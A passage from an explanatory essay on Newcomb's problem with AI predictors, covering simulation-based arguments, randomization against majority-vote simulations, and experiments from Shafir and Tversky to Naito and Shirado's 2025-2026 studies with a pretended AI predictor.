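Neal deals with this by trial and error. He thinks asking people what they would do is no use, because answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what people do when the money is real. So the organizers tell a sample of people that they face an actual Newcomb problem with an AI of, say, 70% accuracy. This is a lie at this stage, and the organizers may have to bribe others to pose as satisfied past participants. They then observe the sample's choices. If the resulting rates allow an accuracy of 70%, the organizers can truthfully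 make the same announcement to the next participants. If the rates allow only 65%, they announce a lower figure to a fresh sample and try again.

The search could fail. People told that the AI is 70% accurate might behave in a way that limits its accuracy to 65%, people told 65% might limit it to 60%, and so on down to a coin toss. Neal considers this possible but unlikely. A lower announced accuracy may lead more people to take both boxes, but he sees little reason for it to make them harder to predict. His own example supports him, since the AI has an accuracy of 94% in a population where 96% take both boxes. The AI can predict well even if one-boxers are rare, as long as they are concentrated in categories it can recognize.

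## An AI that predicts by simulating the person

Neal doubts that sorting people into categories could ever predict their choices with an accuracy of, say, 0.9999. A person's choice may depend on whether she recalls a certain memory while deliberating, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict such choices, he argues, an AI would have to measure her brain and body in great detail and then simulate her deliberating, faster than real time. It would also have to simulate the room, since the room affects her thoughts. The AI would fill the opaque box only if the simulated person took one box.

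No existing technology comes close to simulating a person, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Nobody can yet answer the empirical question of whether a coarser copy would nearly always make the same choice as the original. Neal guesses that it would fail for some people, whose decisions depend on details too fine to measure. An AI chooser running on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about humans. If an AI could simulate a human accurately enough to predict their choice, though, even a follower of CDT might have a reason to take one box.

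### How the copy's choice fills the box

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a person can base her choice on anything she likes, such as the number of letters in the name of a camp counsellor she once hated. An AI that reliably predicts the choice must therefore be able to predict whatever the choice might depend on. Aaronson concluded that the AI has to run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of her. The copy has her thoughts and seems to itself to be standing in front of two boxes. If she pinches herself to check that she is real, the copy does the same, so she can't tell which of the two she is.

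If she is the original, the AI has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, the AI has not yet decided whether to fill the box, and taking only that box causes it to put in the million. Neal proposed a version of this argument in 2006 and sets out what the original receives in each case.

| | She is the original, and the copy took one box | She is the original, and the copy took both | She is the copy, and the original will take one box | She is the copy, and the original will take both |
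|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing in the last two, so neither choice dominates. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the causal advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Under CDT she therefore takes one box, and the argument does not require backward causation. Aaronson, a one-boxer, wrote in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that no other justification for one-boxing makes sense to him.

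EDT recommends one-boxing too, by a margin of $999,000 × R. At high accuracy this is about twice the CDT margin, because under EDT she also counts her choice as evidence that her counterpart will choose the same way.

### The probability of being the copy

The figure of one-half is based on the assumption that the AI always runs exactly one simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an AI that is right only 75% of the time and models it as tossing a coin. On tails it simulates her and follows the copy's choice, and on heads it fills the box at random.

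The original faces the boxes however the coin lands, and the copy faces them only if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe in such cases. On one view ("halfing"), she learns nothing about the coin from finding herself in front of the boxes, so the probability of tails is still 1/2 and the probability that she is the copy is 1/4. On the other ("thirding"), she is equally likely to be the original after heads, the original after tails or the copy, so the probability that she is the copy is 1/3. The causal advantage of one-boxing is $249,250 on the first view and about $332,700 on the second.

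The disagreement affects her choice only when the AI is barely better than chance. Suppose the AI runs a simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. With thirding, CDT favours taking one box when s is above S/L, or 0.001. This corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, the same threshold that EDT gives in the ordinary Newcomb problem. With halfing, the threshold is an accuracy of about 0.501, so between 0.5005 and 0.501 she would take both boxes even though a policy of taking one pays more on average.

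Cooper and colleagues build on thirding for this kind of reason. They prove that if a predictor runs copies of the person and acts on what they choose, the policy with the best average payoff is always among those that CDT accepts. They also prove that no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities can guarantee this when the forecast can jump as the person's chance of one-boxing changes, as it does when an AI rounds to the more likely choice.

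### Objections to causal one-boxing

The argument assumes that the simulation is conscious. Neal relies on functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on the processes it carries out, not on what it is made of. The physicist Patrick Hayden, quoted in FQxI's *Outside the Box*, says it is widely believed that a good enough brain simulation would have experiences just like one's own. Someone who is sure simulations feel nothing can infer from her own experience that she is the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the AI like one that predicts by category, and take both boxes.

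But she would have to be very sure, because CDT favours one box once her probability of being the copy exceeds S / (L + S), about one in a thousand. If she gives functionalism only a 1% chance of being true, and splits that evenly between being the original and the copy, she still expects to gain about $4,000 by taking one box.

The argument for one-boxing also requires the copy to care what the original receives. The copy will never spend any money, and the AI will presumably switch it off soon after it has chosen. If a person would not care about the original if she were the copy, her choice matters to her only if she is the original, so she should decide as though she is. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again. In a reply to a reader, Aaronson simply assumes that her goal is to maximize the real person's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an essay that makes the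 same case for one-boxing, concedes that the theory may fail at this assumption.

Neal answers that such indifference would be bizarre in someone who is never sure she isn't the original, and he doubts that it is even coherent. He says a person changes from minute to minute, so if she cared only about the "me" of this moment, she would not care about her own future either. The comparison is imperfect because her future self will remember today, while the original will never remember what the copy thought. Still, one-boxing is the better choice as long as the copy values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent.

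A third objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The chooser is supposed to know the set-up, including that the AI filled the box before she began to deliberate, and a person who may be the copy does not know that. Neal accepts that one could disqualify the case on this ground, but he thinks Newcomb problems with near-perfect accuracy would then be impossible, since only simulation could deliver such accuracy. Either way, he argues, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not support EDT over CDT. His argument depends on the claim that only a conscious simulation could predict so well, which he argues for but cannot demonstrate.

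The argument also fails if the simulation is so crude that the copy can tell it is in one. The copy would then take one box, and the original, seeing no flaws, would take both and leave with $1,001,000. The AI's prediction would be wrong, and an AI that kept making this error would not stay accurate.

### Functional decision theory without a conscious copy

FDT recommends one-boxing here whether or not anything inside the AI is conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model of the person to be a computer simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper, as long as it follows her decision procedure. Cooper and colleagues observe that the simulation argument lets her influence either her own act or the forecast, depending on whether she is the real person or the simulation, whereas theories like FDT treat her as influencing both.

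Neal calls FDT superfluous in this case. He argues that FDT applies most clearly when the AI's model of the person is extremely accurate, but that such a model is conscious and CDT then gives the same advice. He leaves open whether a non-conscious model could be too faithful to the person to count as prediction by category. The scratch-paper notes may be an example. If an AI worked out on paper, step by step, what the person's principles imply, she could be certain that she was not the notes, so CDT would favour taking both boxes, while FDT would favour taking one.

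To apply FDT there, however, she has to decide whether the notes carry out her reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that there is no real fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process implements. This objection is serious for notes but weak against a neuron-by-neuron simulation, which would count as carrying out her reasoning by almost any standard.

The possibility of being the copy can even lead a follower of CDT to accept FDT's most disputed recommendation, which is to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and full. Suppose the AI makes its prediction by showing the copy two full boxes. A person who sees the million then can't tell whether it is real. If she knows she is the sort of person who takes both boxes, she should suspect it isn't, because an accurate AI would have left the original's box empty. She is then probably the copy, and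 leaving the $1,000 causes the original to find a million.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

An AI that cannot copy a person perfectly might run several simulations, with random differences between them, and predict the choice that most of them make. Neal analyses the case of three simulations where the chooser knows this method. Here q is the probability that she takes both boxes. Each copy uses the same q, but its chance device gives an independent result.

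The original collects the extra $1,000 with probability q, which is worth 1,000q on average. She loses the million only if at least two of the three copies take both boxes. The probability of that is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For small q this is about 3q², so the average loss is about 3,000,000q², and

net gain ≈ 1,000q − 3,000,000q²

The gain is largest where its slope, 1,000 − 6,000,000q, is zero, which is at q = 1/6,000. She then gains about 16.7 cents from the clear box and loses about 8.3 cents from the opaque one, so she ends up 8.3 cents ahead of someone who always takes one box.

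The claim that randomizing never helps against a predictor who simulates the chooser is true for a single simulation but false for three simulations decided by majority vote. With one simulation, a chooser who takes both boxes with probability q gains $1,000q on average but loses $1,000,000q, so Aaronson was right to warn his readers that a coin flip would not get them out of the problem. With three, she loses the million only if at least two copies take both boxes, which for small enough q is much rarer than the original doing so. Randomizing can then raise her expected winnings by about eight cents.

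The gain is small because the clear box holds so little. If it held $100,000, the best q would be about 1.7% and the gain about $840. But with the usual sums, any q above about 1/3,000 leaves her worse off than always taking one box, and a q of 1% costs her $288 on average.

The calculation so far takes the view of an outsider choosing q for her. She reaches the same figure herself if she thinks she has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of being a copy. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). She is indifferent between one box and two when

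1/4 × $1,000 = 3/4 × 2q(1 − q) × $1,000,000

and the small solution is again about 1/6,000. If she were certain that all the others would take one box, her own vote could not change the majority, and under CDT she would take both. Neal concludes that one should not think of the original and the copies as a single person who necessarily makes a single choice.

CDT also accepts a much worse outcome here. If she expects every copy to take both boxes, her vote again changes nothing, so she takes both and the original leaves with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the best policy is among those CDT accepts. A contract to take one box, signed before the AI measures her, would prevent this outcome and cost her only the eight cents. With a single simulation, a follower of CDT who accepts the argument that she may be the copy does not need such a contract. Under FDT, she compares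 values of q as whole policies and would choose 1/6,000 without a contract.

The gain from randomizing depends entirely on the devices giving independent results. If she "randomizes" by checking whether the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, every copy gets the same answer as she does. The same happens if the AI reproduces her coin toss exactly. In both cases, whenever she takes both boxes, all the copies do too, and she gets $999,000 less than if she had taken one box.

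### Language models that imitate a person

A language model that imitates a person has usually learned from many people's writing and choices, and works from a record of that person's own. It can produce the answer she would probably give without repeating her deliberation. If she hears a new argument on her way to the boxes and changes her mind, a language model working from last year's interview would still make the same forecast, whereas a simulation built from measurements of her brain on arrival would reflect the argument's effect on her. With the language model, her position is then much the same as with prediction by category, and both CDT and FDT favour two boxes.

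Aaronson's argument seems to blur this distinction, since he counts anything that is enough to predict a person's behaviour as another instance of that person. One of his readers objected that the predictor needs to forecast only which boxes a person takes, which might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could tie the choice to any memory she liked, such as a camp counsellor's name. Few people would do this, though, and an AI could be right about nearly everyone else without knowing such details.

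A language model that writes out reasoning in her style before it answers is a harder case. If its steps follow hers closely enough, a follower of FDT may count the model as running her decision procedure and take one box. Under CDT she would take one box only if she thought she might be the model, although at the usual stakes a probability of one in a thousand would again be enough. The AI's accuracy gives her some evidence about whether she might be the model. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough to mistake itself for the real person and yet right only 70% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy of the digital twins described earlier.

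## Early experiments with a pretended predictor

Researchers began asking how people choose against a predictor decades before any AI could forecast an individual's choice, so they had to describe an imaginary predictor or pretend to have a real one. Nozick started by asking his friends and students. He wrote that they seemed to "divide almost evenly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*), and each half thought the other was being silly.

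The readers of *Scientific American* were less evenly split. Of the 652 who wrote in with a choice, 483 (74%) would take one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which gathers the early results and adds two experiments, notes that these readers were not a random sample. They had also just read an argument for each side, so their choices partly reflected what they thought of those arguments.

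MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The participants also may not have understood that their choice had no influence on the prediction. They may have assumed backward causation, in which taking one box now causes the predictor to have filled it earlier. CDT also recommends one box to anyone who believes this, because she thinks her choice causes the million to be there.

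### Shafir and Tversky's fictitious program

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky made the predictor a computer program to give people less reason to think of backward causation. They published the experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), and Neal reprints most of the instructions.

Forty participants first collected points by answering several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas (a kind of game explained below). The session took about 40 minutes and paid $6 on average. At the end, the experimenters offered each participant one last chance to collect points. They told her that a program "developed recently at MIT" had analysed her preferences throughout the session and had already predicted her choice in this last problem. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. They said that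 so far 92% of the people who took only Box B had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. She told the person in charge her choice before pressing a key to see the points. According to the instructions, this kept the program from changing its guess.

Twenty-six participants (65%) took only Box B, and 14 (35%) took both boxes.

The prediction program did not exist. Shafir and Tversky do not say how they filled Box B, but Neal guesses that they always put 250 points in it to avoid controversy. If he is right, every two-boxer got 270 points and every one-boxer got 250, so two-boxers never faced the penalty described in the instructions.

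A participant who believed the announced figures and followed EDT would have calculated:

E(points | Box B only) = 0.92 × 250 = 230

E(points | both boxes) = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5

If she had followed CDT, she would have taken both boxes, expecting 20 points more than from Box B alone, whatever the program had predicted. Neal classes the program as one that predicts by category, with each pattern of earlier answers forming a category. On the most natural reading, FDT then also favours taking both boxes, as it does against a predictor who knows only a person's nationality.

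Shafir and Tversky later looked for a rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. They found a simple one that correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that the rule would probably do worse with new people, because Shafir and Tversky tested it on the same 40 people they had used to choose it. Still, if the rule had kept that accuracy, EDT would have valued Box B alone at 175 points and both boxes at 92.5. Neal thinks Shafir and Tversky might have been able to replace the pretended predictor with a real one by using his trial-and-error method for finding an accuracy that stays true once announced.

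### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky were mainly interested in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete. Each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both compete. The experimenters told participants the other player's choice in some rounds but not in others.

Participants cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's choice than when they did, whichever choice it was. This is odd if people simply weigh up the two possibilities. Suppose a participant who hasn't heard the other player's choice thinks there is a probability w that he has cooperated. Her chance of cooperating should then be

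w × (her chance if she knew he had cooperated) + (1 − w) × (her chance if she knew he had competed)

An average of two numbers cannot be larger than both of them, but the observed rate was.

Shafir and Tversky called their explanation quasi-magical thinking. According to *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), someone engaged in magical thinking wrongly believes that her action can affect an outcome, while someone engaged in quasi-magical thinking only acts as if she believed this. A player may cooperate as though this would make the other player cooperate, even if she would deny that it could. Shafir and Tversky applied the same account to Newcomb's problem. They held that without backward causation there are no grounds for taking one box, and concluded that the 65% who did so were acting as if their choice could still fill the box.

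But evidential reasoning would produce the same pattern. A follower of EDT who thinks other players reason much as she does will treat her own cooperation as evidence of theirs. Once she knows what the other player has done, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she competes. Likewise, she takes one box when she can't see inside and both boxes when she can. The rates of cooperation therefore can't distinguish quasi-magical thinking from EDT, which Shafir and Tversky rejected.

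A companion paper by the same two psychologists, *The disjunction effect in choice under uncertainty* (1992), suggests a way to tell the difference. People may have one good reason to choose something if an event happens, and a different good reason to choose it if the event doesn't happen. Tversky and Shafir propose that when people don't know which will happen, they are often reluctant to think through each case, and so may choose something else. In their studies, people chose consistently once they were aware of what they would prefer in each case. Taking someone through the cases in Newcomb's problem might therefore change her mind if she had not thought about them. It would not change the mind of a convinced follower of EDT, who already knows that she would take both boxes if she could see inside.

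### Two online studies with a game-show machine

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments that come close to this test, although the researchers did not design them for it. They recruited US residents online and described a version of the problem without boxes. The participant imagines being on a game show whose host offers her $1,000. She can take it, which corresponds to two-boxing, or refuse it, which corresponds to one-boxing. Before the show, a machine predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would refuse, $1 million went into her bank account, which she cannot check until later. The machine has made 2 million predictions without an error. The choice was hypothetical, and participants received a flat $1 in the first study and $1.50 in the second.

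In the first study, 84 of 99 participants (85%) refused the $1,000, compared with 31 of 92 (34%) in the second. The difference of 51 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers had changed three things in the second study. They added a sentence saying that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects about people before they arrive. They recruited participants through the website Prolific instead of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also asked four questions instead of two to check that participants had understood the payoffs. The questions in the first study covered only cases in which the machine is right, while those in the second also covered cases in which it is wrong.

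The researchers suspect that these questions made most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the prediction came from and still found a majority of one-boxers. Someone who has thought only about correct predictions compares $1 million with $1,000. If she also has to work out that taking the $1,000 after a wrong prediction leaves her with $1,001,000, she is more likely to notice that the million is either already in her account or not. This fits Tversky and Shafir's finding that thinking through the cases changes people's choices. The researchers' own explanation, which is close to the idea of quasi-magical thinking, is that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal, and stop doing so when the questions draw attention to the machine's possible errors.

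However, they did not run a study in which only the questions changed. They also excluded 71% of the people they recruited in each study, for failing to follow instructions, failing attention checks or answering a comprehension question wrongly. To stay in the second study, participants had to correctly work out the payoffs for wrong predictions. People who can do this may already be more inclined to take the $1,000, so the questions may have selected two-boxers without persuading anyone.

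The researchers also tested a distinction that many defenders of CDT rely on. A two-boxer can think it right to take the $1,000 and still hope to learn that she refused it, because having refused it would be excellent evidence that she is a millionaire. The researchers therefore asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, briefly unable to remember their decision, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

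| | Would prefer to learn they took the $1,000 | Would prefer to learn they refused it |
|---|---|---|
| First study, took the $1,000 | 9 | 6 |
| First study, refused it | 8 | 76 |
| Second study, took the $1,000 | 56 | 5 |
| Second study, refused it | 1 | 30 |

Most people preferred to learn that they had done what they had just chosen. The researchers conclude that two-boxers without training in philosophy generally don't distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had done. They also conclude that people's intuitions agree with CDT, because people refuse the $1,000 only when they tacitly assume a causal connection.

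The table does not fit well with that second conclusion. CDT and EDT disagree about what to do, but they agree about which news is better. If the machine is almost never wrong, people who learn that they took the $1,000 also learn that they almost certainly missed the million. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second study preferred this news. They may have just repeated their previous answer, or they may have ignored the machine's record, in which case they would have taken the $1,000 under any theory.

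The researchers also suggested that people may two-box because they care less about what is already over. The same attitude may lead many people to prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future. But two-boxers were no more likely than one-boxers to have this preference in either study.

### Objections to the experiments

Neal argues that Shafir and Tversky's participants did not face a genuine Newcomb problem. He puts the stakes at around a dollar. If 250 points were worth a dollar, the 20 points in Box A were worth eight cents, which a participant might give up just to see whether the program had guessed right. Such small stakes also gave participants little reason to question the program's announced record or to think for long. Neal adds that the experimenters may have limited the time, if only because people in a laboratory don't usually spend an hour on one question.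 In the online studies, by contrast, participants could not win or lose anything by choosing.

The claim about the program's record was a lie, although Neal accepts that participants seem to have believed it and that their belief may be enough. He is less sure that they thought the figures applied to them personally. Participants who suspected some deception would have had another reason to take one box. Let c be the probability, in a participant's eyes, that the experimenters will secretly fill Box B to match whatever she says. Taking only Box B then gains her 230 points if they cheat and costs her 20 if they don't, so CDT itself favours one box when

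c × 230 > (1 − c) × 20

which simplifies to c > 0.08. The instruction to tell the person in charge before pressing a key was meant to prevent this kind of suspicion, but it would not reassure anyone who distrusted the person in charge.

With $1,000 and $1 million the threshold falls to 0.001. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that the philosopher Dilip Ninan has used this kind of reasoning to deny that the appeal of one-boxing shows that people have evidential intuitions. He argues that anyone facing the boxes should give at least a small probability to her choice affecting their contents, and under CDT a small probability is enough to justify one-boxing. Ninan also notes that people do not have the same intuitions about medical cases such as the smoking lesion, where the evidence has the same structure. If he is right, a large majority for one-boxing would not support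 EDT, even in better experiments.

Ahmed objects on different grounds. He suggests that Shafir and Tversky's participants thought the program predicted their choice by identifying what caused their first inclinations. If so, by the tickle defence, EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes, and the 65% who took one box acted against both theories. Neal agrees that this would follow, but sees little reason to think that participants understood the program this way. The instructions mention only the pattern of a participant's preferences and a prediction of her preference in the final problem. Ahmed's suggestion remains a guess, since nobody asked the participants how they thought the program worked.

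### How philosophers answer

Professional philosophers have had much more time to think about Newcomb's problem than people in a 40-minute session. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* put 100 philosophical questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, 714 of whom skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or were not familiar enough with it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the remaining 1,071 accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

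In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 292 philosophers favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one, so about 60% of those who took a side were two-boxers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 43% in comparable departments favoured two boxes and 28% favoured one, so the two-boxers' share had barely changed, at about 61%.

Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. Among the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Perhaps long reflection turns people into two-boxers, and participants in a short experiment might have chosen differently with more time. But people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists, or students may pick up the view from their teachers. The *Scientific American* readers, who had seen both arguments and could take as long as they liked, still favoured one box by almost three to one.

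### Accuracy, stakes and commitment

Shafir and Tversky and the online researchers kept the predictor's announced accuracy and the sums of money fixed within each experiment. Comparing the experiments does not help much in working out how either affects people's choices. The large prize was 12.5 times the small one in Shafir and Tversky's problem and a thousand times in the online studies, but the two online studies used the same sums and the same flawless record and still got opposite majorities. These experiments therefore cannot settle whether Nozick or Neal is right about how people would choose at an accuracy of 0.6.

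None of the three experiments let participants commit themselves or randomize. In Shafir and Tversky's design, a commitment would have come too late to help, because the program had supposedly finished analysing a participant's answers before she heard about the boxes. A binding promise to take only Box B would have left her with 20 fewer points than taking both boxes, and a coin toss with 10 fewer on average. To study precommitment, the experimenters would have had to describe the final problem before the first question and let participants bind themselves then, so that the program could use the commitment in its prediction. To study randomization, they would also have had to explain what the program predicts for someone who tosses a coin.

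## Experiments of 2025 and 2026 with an AI as predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026), two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money and a predictor presented as an AI. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* reports four online studies with 1,305 people, and they preregistered the design of each one. Unlike Shafir and Tversky, they did not tell participants about any past successes, so participants had to judge for themselves how well the AI could predict them.

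In the three paid studies, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Participants read in the instructions that the AI's prediction had already determined Box B's contents and that nothing could now change them. They had to pass a comprehension check before choosing.

### An AI compared with a random device

Study 1, in February 2025, had 200 participants. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and read that an AI would predict their choice. The other half saw a picker wheel that determined at random whether Box B would hold the $3. In the AI group, 41 of 100 took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group.

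Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes when a wheel fills Box B, because a person's choice then neither affects nor reveals what is inside. The 26 people who took only Box B in that case gave up a dollar for nothing. Perhaps they misunderstood the task or didn't care much about a dollar. Some of the 41 presumably had the same reasons, so the effect of the AI is the difference of 15 percentage points.

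Study 2 repeated the comparison about ten months later with 601 people and varied whether they interacted with the predictor first. Some participants exchanged eight messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, then about luck, risk and regret. Naito and Shirado had instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted, and to end by saying it knew what they would do, without revealing what that was. Participants in the corresponding random condition watched ten trial draws.

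| Share taking only Box B | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |

A conversation in which a chatbot pretended over eight messages to read the participant's character had no detectable effect beyond that of calling the predictor an AI.

Pooling both studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. The odds roughly doubled in Study 1 and rose more than fourfold in Study 2. Most of this difference comes from the random conditions, since the share who one-boxed with the AI was nearly the same in both studies.

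The stakes here are hardly larger than the dollar or so that Neal thought too little in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Indifference to such small stakes can't explain why one-boxing was so much more common with the AI than with the random device, because both groups played for the same amount. But an interest in the AI itself could explain it, for example if some people wanted to see the AI succeed.

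The small ratio between the two sums also weakens the explanation that some participants who took one box were following CDT but suspected that the experimenters would fill Box B to match their choice. Taking only Box B gains such a participant $2 if the experimenters do this and costs her $1 if they don't, so she would have to think it more than one-third likely, whereas the threshold in Shafir and Tversky's experiment was 8%. Some participants may have been that suspicious, but probably not many.

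Unlike Shafir and Tversky's participants, these participants could try to influence the prediction through the chat. They had read about the boxes before they met the chatbot, so anyone who thought the AI would base its forecast on the conversation could have tried to sound like a one-boxer and then taken both boxes. CDT would recommend precommitting during the chat, with a binding promise to take only Box B, if the promise raised the chance of that box being full by more than S/L, which is one third at these stakes. The design offered no way to make such a promise, and since no real forecast depended on the chat, keeping one would only have cost the participant a dollar.

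### Jobs, data plans and freelance work

Study 3, in March 2026, replaced the boxes with three imagined situations. Each of the 303 participants received a flat payment and answered all three: one with an AI predictor, one with a human predictor and one with no prediction.

In the first situation, a job candidate has finished interviewing with one company and must decide whether to accept an interview with another. The first company makes offers only to people it predicts will not interview elsewhere, and its decision is already final. Accepting the interview corresponds to two-boxing. In the second, a phone company has given a discounted plan to customers it predicts will use little data, and a customer who doesn't yet know whether she got the plan can claim a free 5GB coupon. In the third, a freelancer can apply for just a well-paid task or for a poorly paid one as well. The platform has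 already given priority for the well-paid task to people it predicted would apply for nothing else.

Across the three situations, 26.7% of participants made the one-boxing choice when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Both kinds of prediction clearly increased one-boxing. The AI's effect was, if anything, weaker (p = 0.032 for the difference), which counts against the idea that people defer to AI in particular. Naito and Shirado accept this and suggest that people often organize their behaviour around what institutions and audiences expect of them.

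These situations are more realistic than boxes of money, but the choices people make in them are harder to interpret. The candidate may turn down the second interview out of loyalty, or because she thinks employers disapprove of people who keep looking. The phone company predicts whether somebody is a heavy user, not whether she will claim a coupon, so declining the coupon is only weak evidence of having the discount.

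The theories would also apply differently to the three predictors. The hiring AI looks for patterns among past candidates, so it is a category predictor. On the most natural reading, FDT then agrees with CDT that the candidate should go to the interview. Participants read that the platform's AI builds psychological models of its users. If such a model matches the freelancer's reasoning closely enough, FDT could favour applying for the well-paid task alone, but participants had no way of knowing how close the match was.

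### The cost of taking one box

Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures come from the same count. In the AI conditions of Studies 1 and 2, 172 of 401 people (42.9%) took only Box B, and each of them gave up $1. If the AI predicts one-boxing for everybody, Box B is always full and a two-boxer gets $4. The average loss compared with everyone taking both boxes is then

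0.429 × $1 / $4 = 10.7%

If the AI predicts two-boxing for everybody, Box B is always empty, a two-boxer gets $1, and the loss is

0.429 × $1 / $1 = 42.9%

Each calculation assumes the prediction is the same whatever people choose. This assumption was correct for these experiments because no AI predicted anything. In Study 1, for example, the program always "predicted" one-boxing, so every one-boxer got $3 and every two-boxer got $4.

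The main limit of the studies is that they measure how people respond to a supposed predictor, against which one-boxing only loses money. Against an AI that really could predict them, the people who one-boxed might have earned more than two-boxers. If the AI's accuracy were R, a one-boxer would average 3 × R dollars and a two-boxer 1 + 3 × (1 − R) dollars.

| Accuracy R | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers | Average for a group in which 42.9% take one box |
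|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.80 | $2.20 | $2.03 |
| 2/3 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.7 | $2.10 | $1.90 | $1.99 |
| 0.9 | $2.70 | $1.30 | $1.90 |

A group that chose as these participants did would earn 8% less than a group of two-boxers if the AI's accuracy were 0.6, and 46% more if it were 0.9. The 46% figure assumes that the AI would still be right 90% of the time in a group of only two-boxers, which might not be true if it bases its predictions on people's backgrounds.

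At these stakes, EDT's break-even accuracy is two-thirds, compared with 0.5005 in the classic version, so this is a more demanding test of evidential reasoning.

### How accurate people thought the AI was

In Study 2, after choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how many times out of 100 fresh attempts the predictor would match their choice. The average estimate was 62.1 for the AI without interaction and 62.9 for the chatbot. For the random devices it was 50.4 and 49.7, which is about right.

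So people credited the AI with some predictive ability without being given any evidence of it. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reported a similar result. Its 238 participants received fictitious predictions about their own behaviour and found those attributed to AI highly believable. Participants who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe predictions attributed to astrology.

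A follower of EDT who held the average belief, an accuracy of 62%, would be below the two-thirds mark. She would value Box B alone at about $1.86 and both boxes at about $2.14, so she would take both. The average alone doesn't rule out evidential reasoning, because many people could have answered 80 and taken one box for that reason. But one-boxers would then have given noticeably higher estimates than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between them in either AI condition (p = 0.080 without interaction and p = 0.634 with it).

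Each participant estimated how often the AI would correctly predict her own choice, but EDT's recommendation also depends on the probability that the AI would have predicted the other choice correctly. Suppose a one-boxer answers 62. If she thinks the AI is equally good at predicting two-boxers, EDT recommends taking both boxes. But if she thinks it spots two-boxers 75% of the time, the chance of a full box is 62% given one box and 25% given both. The difference of 37 points exceeds the required third, so EDT supports her choice. A two-boxer might answer 90 because she thinks the AI predicts two-boxing for everyone. Asking for both probabilities would have been a much better test.

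Naito and Shirado also looked for traits associated with one-boxing. They found no association with age, sex, beliefs about free will or feelings towards AI. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the effect. People who like taking risks were also more likely to take one box, which makes sense because doing so means giving up a guaranteed dollar. These comparisons were exploratory and covered many traits, so some of the associations could be flukes.

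### Predictive binding

Since perceived accuracy did not separate one-boxers from two-boxers, Naito and Shirado propose a second ingredient. They distinguish a person's anticipated action, meaning what she expects herself to do, from the action she eventually takes. Their model has two probabilities:

p = the probability that the AI's prediction matches her anticipated action

q = the probability that her eventual action matches her anticipated action

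When perceived predictiveness (p) and internal coherence (q) are both high, the prediction and the action seem to the chooser tied together through "what I will do", and she considers only two outcomes, taking one box with $3 in it or taking both boxes with $1 in total. The paper calls this predictive binding.

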